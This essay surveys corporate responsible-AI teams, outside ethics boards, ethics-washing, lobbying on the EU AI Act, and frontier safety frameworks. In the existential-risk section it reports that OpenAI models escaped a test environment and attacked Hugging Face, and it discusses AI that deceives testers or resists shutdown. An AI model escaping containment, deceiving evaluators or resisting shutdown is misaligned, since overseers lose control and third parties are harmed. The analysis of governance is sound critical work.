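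The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put its responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Google also finished an internal investigation of Gebru's exit. It did not publish the findings, but it changed how it handles some departures and reviews papers on sensitive topics, and promised its board quarterly reports on diversity goals. Croak later announced plans to double the AI ethics staff to 200. None of the announced changes gave researchers a right to publish over management's objection. In December 2020, Reuters had reported that a manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in another paper.

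Blake Lemoine's dispute with Google in 2022 was mainly about the interests of an AI system, whereas Gebru and Mitchell were concerned about the people such systems affected. Lemoine, an engineer in the responsible-AI organisation, was testing a chatbot called LaMDA for hate speech and became convinced that it was sentient. Google looked into the claim and called it "wholly unfounded", and most outside experts agreed. He published conversations with the chatbot, and Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Gebru and Mitchell wrote in the Washington Post that they had warned Google people would see a mind behind fluent text.

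### Advice to product teams

Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's META (machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability) team, which could test the company's live algorithms and publish the results. Few such teams can do this. In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's automatic picture cropping seemed to favour white faces. The team gave the algorithm pairs of faces and recorded which one it kept in view. In May 2021 Twitter reported an 8% departure from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and 4% in favour of white people over black people. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, and began showing whole images on phones.

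That summer the team ran a "bias bounty", offering outsiders prizes of up to $3,500 for finding further harms in the cropping code. The winner showed that the code favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. In October Twitter published research showing that its ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied. The audit contributed to the removal of the cropping feature, but users had already embarrassed the company and Twitter probably lost little by giving it up.

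Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half the staff a week later, including nearly all of the META ethics team. He said there was no choice because the company was losing over $4 million a day, but he gave no separate reason for the cuts to that team.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's principles before a release. It had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022 and eliminated it on 6 March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI.

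The team had recently been studying products built on OpenAI's models. It tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written requests, and found that naming an artist and a medium was enough to produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned in a memo that this could harm artists' incomes and Microsoft's reputation. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns, which could also be true if it made other changes.

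John Montgomery, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the team, explained the October cuts in a meeting, a recording of which Platformer obtained. He described very high pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused. He said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into the product teams. Microsoft later said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years.

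This explanation has some merit. Microsoft transferred rather than dismissed most of the team's members in October, and advisers inside a product team can hear about a design earlier than a central office. But they may then answer to the manager whose launch they want to delay, and Montgomery's account of the pressure suggests why that matters. Former members also said that product staff often could not work out how the central Office's principles applied to them, the problem their team was meant to solve.

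Facebook, now Meta, set up its Responsible AI team in 2018. The team built tools such as Fairness Flow, which let engineers compare a model's accuracy across groups. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Karen Hao (2021) reported that executives had steered the team towards work on bias and away from studying whether the ranking algorithms spread misinformation and polarised users, which could have reduced engagement. Facebook disputed her account. If she was right, executives weakened the team by limiting what it could study, before it had any advice for them to reject.

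Meta broke up its responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta's explanation resembled Microsoft's. It said the change would bring the staff closer to the development of its main products and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated problems, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta,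 told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not evaluate them mainly on privacy. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual review.

### Outside advisers

Outside advisers do not need the company's salary and can resign publicly without losing their careers. Google, DeepMind and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, all recruited them but gave them quite different levels of access.

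| Body | What it could see | What it could stop | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ATEAC, 2019 | Nothing, as it never met | Nothing | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| DeepMind Health's review panel, 2016–2018 | Staff, documents and audits it commissioned | Nothing, but it could publish its findings | DeepMind closed it when its health work moved to Google |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society, from 2017 | Its own research, with outside fellows advising | Nothing | DeepMind absorbed the work into other teams |
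| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Plans for new police technology | Nothing, though Axon had promised to consult it | Nine members resigned |

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined his seat. Google then ended the council, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment". The council never gave any advice, so the episode is little evidence of whether outside advice works, but it shows that employees had more influence than the advisers.

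DeepMind's health panel was a more serious attempt. DeepMind was building an app to alert doctors to kidney injury, using the records of about 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free hospital trust in London. The panel's nine unpaid reviewers could question staff, commission technical and legal checks, and publish their findings. In their 2018 report they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google. A few months later DeepMind announced that the app team would join Google, and closed the panel, saying it was unsuited to a global business. Critics pointed out that DeepMind had promised never to connect patient data to Google accounts or services. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. Britain's data protection regulator, which unlike the panel had legal powers, had ruled in 2017 that the trust broke the law by sharing the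 records.

DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit with its own staff and outside fellows. It studied topics such as fairness and the economic effects of AI. Because it had no formal role in approving DeepMind's products, it was less likely to clash with management, but it also had little leverage if it did.

In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted 8 to 4 against it. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, a much larger plan than the trial the board had rejected. Nine board members resigned, and Smith paused the project as their decision became public.

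The resignation of Axon's advisers, and the bad publicity that came with it, seems to have achieved what their vote had not, but it also removed the critics from the board. Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and in December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Axon called the trial early-stage research and said the technology had become more accurate. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the old board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside testing.

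### Google's reorganisations in 2024 and 2026

Google has kept its responsibility staff but moved them several times. In January 2024 the Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the AI principles, lost its founder, Jen Gennai. Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The team had done more than 500 reviews the previous year, BTW Media reported. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

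Three months later, Sundar Pichai moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind. He wrote in a memo, *Building for our AI future*, that the purpose was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also told employees in the memo that Google was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Dean left Google, Fortune (2026) reported. Later that month, news emerged that Google would move about 90 responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Google planned the transfer for early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

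The employees Google was moving out of DeepMind tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Some feared that the move would make their research less independent and limit their access to Gemini's developers, so that they would not know which questions to ask. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

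The Responsible Innovation team also belonged to global affairs when it did its 500 reviews, so being placed there does not settle the matter by itself. But that team checked proposals that other people brought to it, whereas testers of a new model need early access to the model and its developers. Google did not explain in its statement how the testers will keep that access. Two years earlier, Pichai had moved staff in the opposite direction for the sake of that access.

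## Ethics-washing, industry influence and the dispute over existential risk

Google, Microsoft and Meta each gave a respectable reason for moving or cutting their responsible AI staff. Critics who allege ethics-washing explain the whole pattern more simply, saying that companies wanted principles, panels and teams mainly for show.

### What counts as ethics-washing

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, compared 15 published definitions of ethics-washing and found that all of them describe a company that signals a commitment to ethics but whose intentions or behaviour do not sufficiently match it. Their own definition considers only behaviour, because outsiders can observe it. A company that behaves badly but never advertised its ethics is therefore not ethics-washing. Awkwardly, this means Google became less open to the charge when it deleted the weapons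 clause from its AI principles.

Sincere failure is harder to distinguish from ethics-washing. Under this definition, a company that meant its promise but fell far short could still be ethics-washing, and the paper doesn't specify how large the gap between promise and conduct must be. I would look at what the company does once it knows about the gap. A sincere company corrects either its conduct or its advertising, while an ethics-washing company changes neither. Microsoft, for example, improved its face-analysis system after *Gender Shades*.

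Wagner (2018) made an early version of the ethics-washing charge in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, calling ethics the new "industry self-regulation". His best example is a government body, the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not just enforce those rights. Putting them into a voluntary document makes them sound optional. He wanted serious ethical frameworks to include independent oversight and to state what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law.

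The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote those guidelines. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI that hides the fact that it is AI. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, industry members succeeded in removing the term "red lines" from the document. Companies and their lobby groups held 26 of the group's 52 seats, and ethics specialists held four.

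Metzinger thinks companies cultivate ethical debate to delay legislation. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described such debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy", though he also considered the guidelines the best in the world. The group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, which is some evidence of delay. But the Commission proposed a binding AI Act in 2021, and the law that followed in 2024 bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Some of Metzinger's red lines therefore returned as binding law, though not the one on autonomous weapons, because the Act excludes military uses.

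Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies misuse the word "ethics" but warns against treating moral philosophy itself as a public relations tool or an alternative to political organising, as critics had begun to do. She sees it as a way of asking which policies are justified, including whether a company should regulate itself at all. I think she is right, because anyone who condemns ethics-washing is already making a moral argument.

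### Testing an ethics office for power

Biddle and colleagues offer a test for one common kind of ethics-washing, the office that exists only as a symbol. They borrow a 1970s theory of power inside organisations and argue that an office with power is not merely symbolic. An office has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central, meaning that its work connects with other units' work and that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation. Google's outside council, ATEAC, fails the test because it could only have given advice that product teams were free to ignore.

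Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is harder to judge. It deals with real uncertainty about how people will use or misuse a product, and few other units have its record of past cases. It also seems central, since teams must report sensitive uses to it and it can attach conditions to a release. Biddle and colleagues would next ask whether the office ever uses a right to refuse, and Microsoft's published case counts do not settle that. The office is probably more than symbolic, but that does not clear the company. The paper also describes a "selectively committed" office, which has power but which the company bypasses when a deadline matters, and it cites the reporting on Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team did worse on centrality, because the company closed it and kept launching products.

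### What research funding can show

The charge of capture concerns people outside the company. Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and described the experience in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame distinguishes three possible legal regimes for a technology: no binding rules, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and restrictive rules that ban or curb its use. Companies can accept the first two. In Ochigame's account, research on making face recognition "fair" helps them by shifting the debate from whether police should have it to how accurate it is.

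The most specific evidence concerns a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded that courts should not use these tools. The Partnership on AI, to which the Media Lab belonged, drafted a statement listing minimum requirements for using them responsibly. Ito complained privately that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member. After criticism, the Partnership added that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention. Ochigame points out that the Partnership gave up little by adding this, since none of the big member companies sold such tools. For the same reason, the case is weaker evidence that companies were protecting a product. Ochigame's account is first-hand and quotes emails, though it comes from a participant who lost the argument.

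In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how common industry funding is among AI ethics researchers. They looked up every tenure-track research professor of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and counted 49 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Adding graduate funding and past employment, including internships, raised the figure to 32 of 33 (97%).

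These percentages are easy to overinterpret. If all 16 professors with unknown funding had taken no money, the 58% would fall to 39% and the 97% to 65%. A single internship years earlier counts as a tie. The study's tables also show that 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding, again 58%, had received direct grants. Companies were funding AI research in general, and at these four elite departments they funded ethics researchers at about the same rate as everyone else. The brothers say they cannot prove that companies intended to influence anyone, but they argue that money skews research even without that intent, because people choose questions a funder will like.

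They may be right, but showing bias requires comparing the conclusions of industry-funded researchers with those of others. Barnes and Bero did this in 1998 for review articles on passive smoking. Authors with tobacco industry ties found it harmless in 94% of their reviews, against 13% for other authors. The Grey Hoodie study relies on the analogy with tobacco research but has no such comparison. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, comes a little closer by analysing about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite unfunded work less. This could mean that the field's interests are narrowing, or just that funded groups work on the same topics.

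Funded researchers reply that nobody tells them what to write. Facebook gave $7.5 million to an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich in 2019, and Metzinger named it as an example of ethics-washing. The institute's head, Christoph Lütge, said in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* that the agreement left it "entirely free" in its research. He planned to spend the money on temporary posts so that the institute would have less reason to seek a renewal from Facebook. Researchers at several funded institutions told the New Statesman that they felt no outward pressure, though one, speaking anonymously, described a subtle influence. These accounts are weak evidence, since people are poor judges of their own bias. Stronger evidence in the researchers' favour is that Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when she co-wrote the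 study that embarrassed Microsoft.

Abdalla and Abdalla also concede that critics often need companies' permission to study their systems, so refusing all contact would make that research harder. Disclosing industry ties would be a modest start. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry ties of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

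### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

If companies use voluntary ethics to weaken law, we would expect them to praise regulation in public, ask for less of it in private, and offer their own safeguards instead. OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern fairly well. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that powerful AI needed regulation and suggested licences. The following month Billy Perrigo of Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, the company argued that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, so the Act's strictest requirements should apply to particular uses. OpenAI said officials had asked for an overview of how it deployed such systems safely.

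In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for large general-purpose models, initially without penalties. Developers would have published model cards, so a tool from the responsible-AI movement served as an argument against law. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against binding rules for these models.

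The final text of the EU AI Act was a compromise. As OpenAI had wanted, it does not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. But instead of letting developers regulate themselves, as had been proposed, it legally requires them to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents.

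Companies then tried to delay the rules. In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, asked for a pause, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission first refused. In November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One practical reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026. By this stage the companies were arguing mostly about cost and competitiveness, and had little need to invoke ethics to resist regulation.

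### The objection from existential risk

The EU expert group also deleted a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had discussed AI that might become independent of human control. This time two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to walk out, according to Klöver and Fanta. A footnote remained, saying that many members thought such risks unrealistic.

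People worried about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, see this as typical of responsible AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, told CNN that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over.

The complaint has a technical argument behind it. A fairness test needs a task with known answers and a system that behaves the same way in the test as in use. An impact assessment lists foreseeable harms and assumes the company can fix or withdraw the product. A system able to deceive its testers or resist shutdown would defeat both methods. Review before release can also come too late. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform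 for sharing AI models. A launch review would not have stopped the attack because no product was being launched.

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, answered a version of this objection in March 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute cited their paper and called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. They replied that the letter had buried some sensible proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, under hype about powerful digital minds. They said the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and listed exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do.

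Gebru and Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements inspired both the race to build general AI and the fear of it. Their engineering argument seems stronger to me. They argue that nobody can specify what a system meant to do everything should do, so nobody can test it properly, and that developers should build systems with a defined purpose. The history matters less, because the soundness of an argument about losing control of AI doesn't depend on who first made it, and many who now make it have no connection to these movements.

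The two camps also disagree about whether warnings of existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which they still ranked higher. This is good evidence that such headlines don't distract the public, but it is little evidence about lawmakers or research funders, whose time and money are more limited.

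Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Atoosa Kasirzadeh suggests one way to connect the two fields in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Besides a sudden takeover, she describes smaller harms, such as manipulation and insecure systems, that accumulate and gradually weaken society until a shock does irreversible damage. On that view, auditing for present harms also reduces existential risk, though such audits still would not detect a deceptive model.

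### From responsible AI to frontier safety

Companies changed their vocabulary in the same period. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. These still covered bias and privacy, along with outside testing and protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that eventually signed on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half, and the average for protecting weights was 17%.

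Frontier safety frameworks followed, beginning with Anthropic's in September 2023. In these documents, companies name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and set out how they will test for them and what safeguards they will add if a model has them. These commitments are more precise than "be socially beneficial" and can apply before release, but they are also narrower and usually don't cover discrimination. Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks from 8% to 35% against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Companies also keep the right to revise their frameworks. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

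State law now limits that freedom somewhat. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They may change it, but they must publish the new version with their reasons. The law also makes one kind of ethics-washing illegal, since false statements about compliance can bring a fine. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

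Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Unlike the 2018 principles, the draft mainly covers how models should behave, and it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The ranking provides a way to resolve conflicts, which the old principles lacked. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knew whether its models would obey it.

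### OpenAI's safety and ethics staff in 2026

Frontier safety teams have a more technical job than the old ethics teams and now have some legal backing, which might help them last longer. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin, both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk separately. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

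This resembles what Microsoft and Meta said when they spread their ethics staff among product teams. Unless Jain has the authority and staff to do so, nobody may put the separate findings together and tell management to wait. California's law does not prevent such a change, because it requires a company to follow its own framework but not to have any particular team.

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left in July, less than a year after arriving from Meta. She had worked on model development, people's interactions with AI and machine consciousness. A Financial Times source said that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had no plans to replace her directly (Ramesh, 2026, *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*). OpenAI replied that ethics does not belong to one person or team and is part of the work of several research groups. This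 arrangement is reasonable if at least one of those groups can refuse to approve a model.
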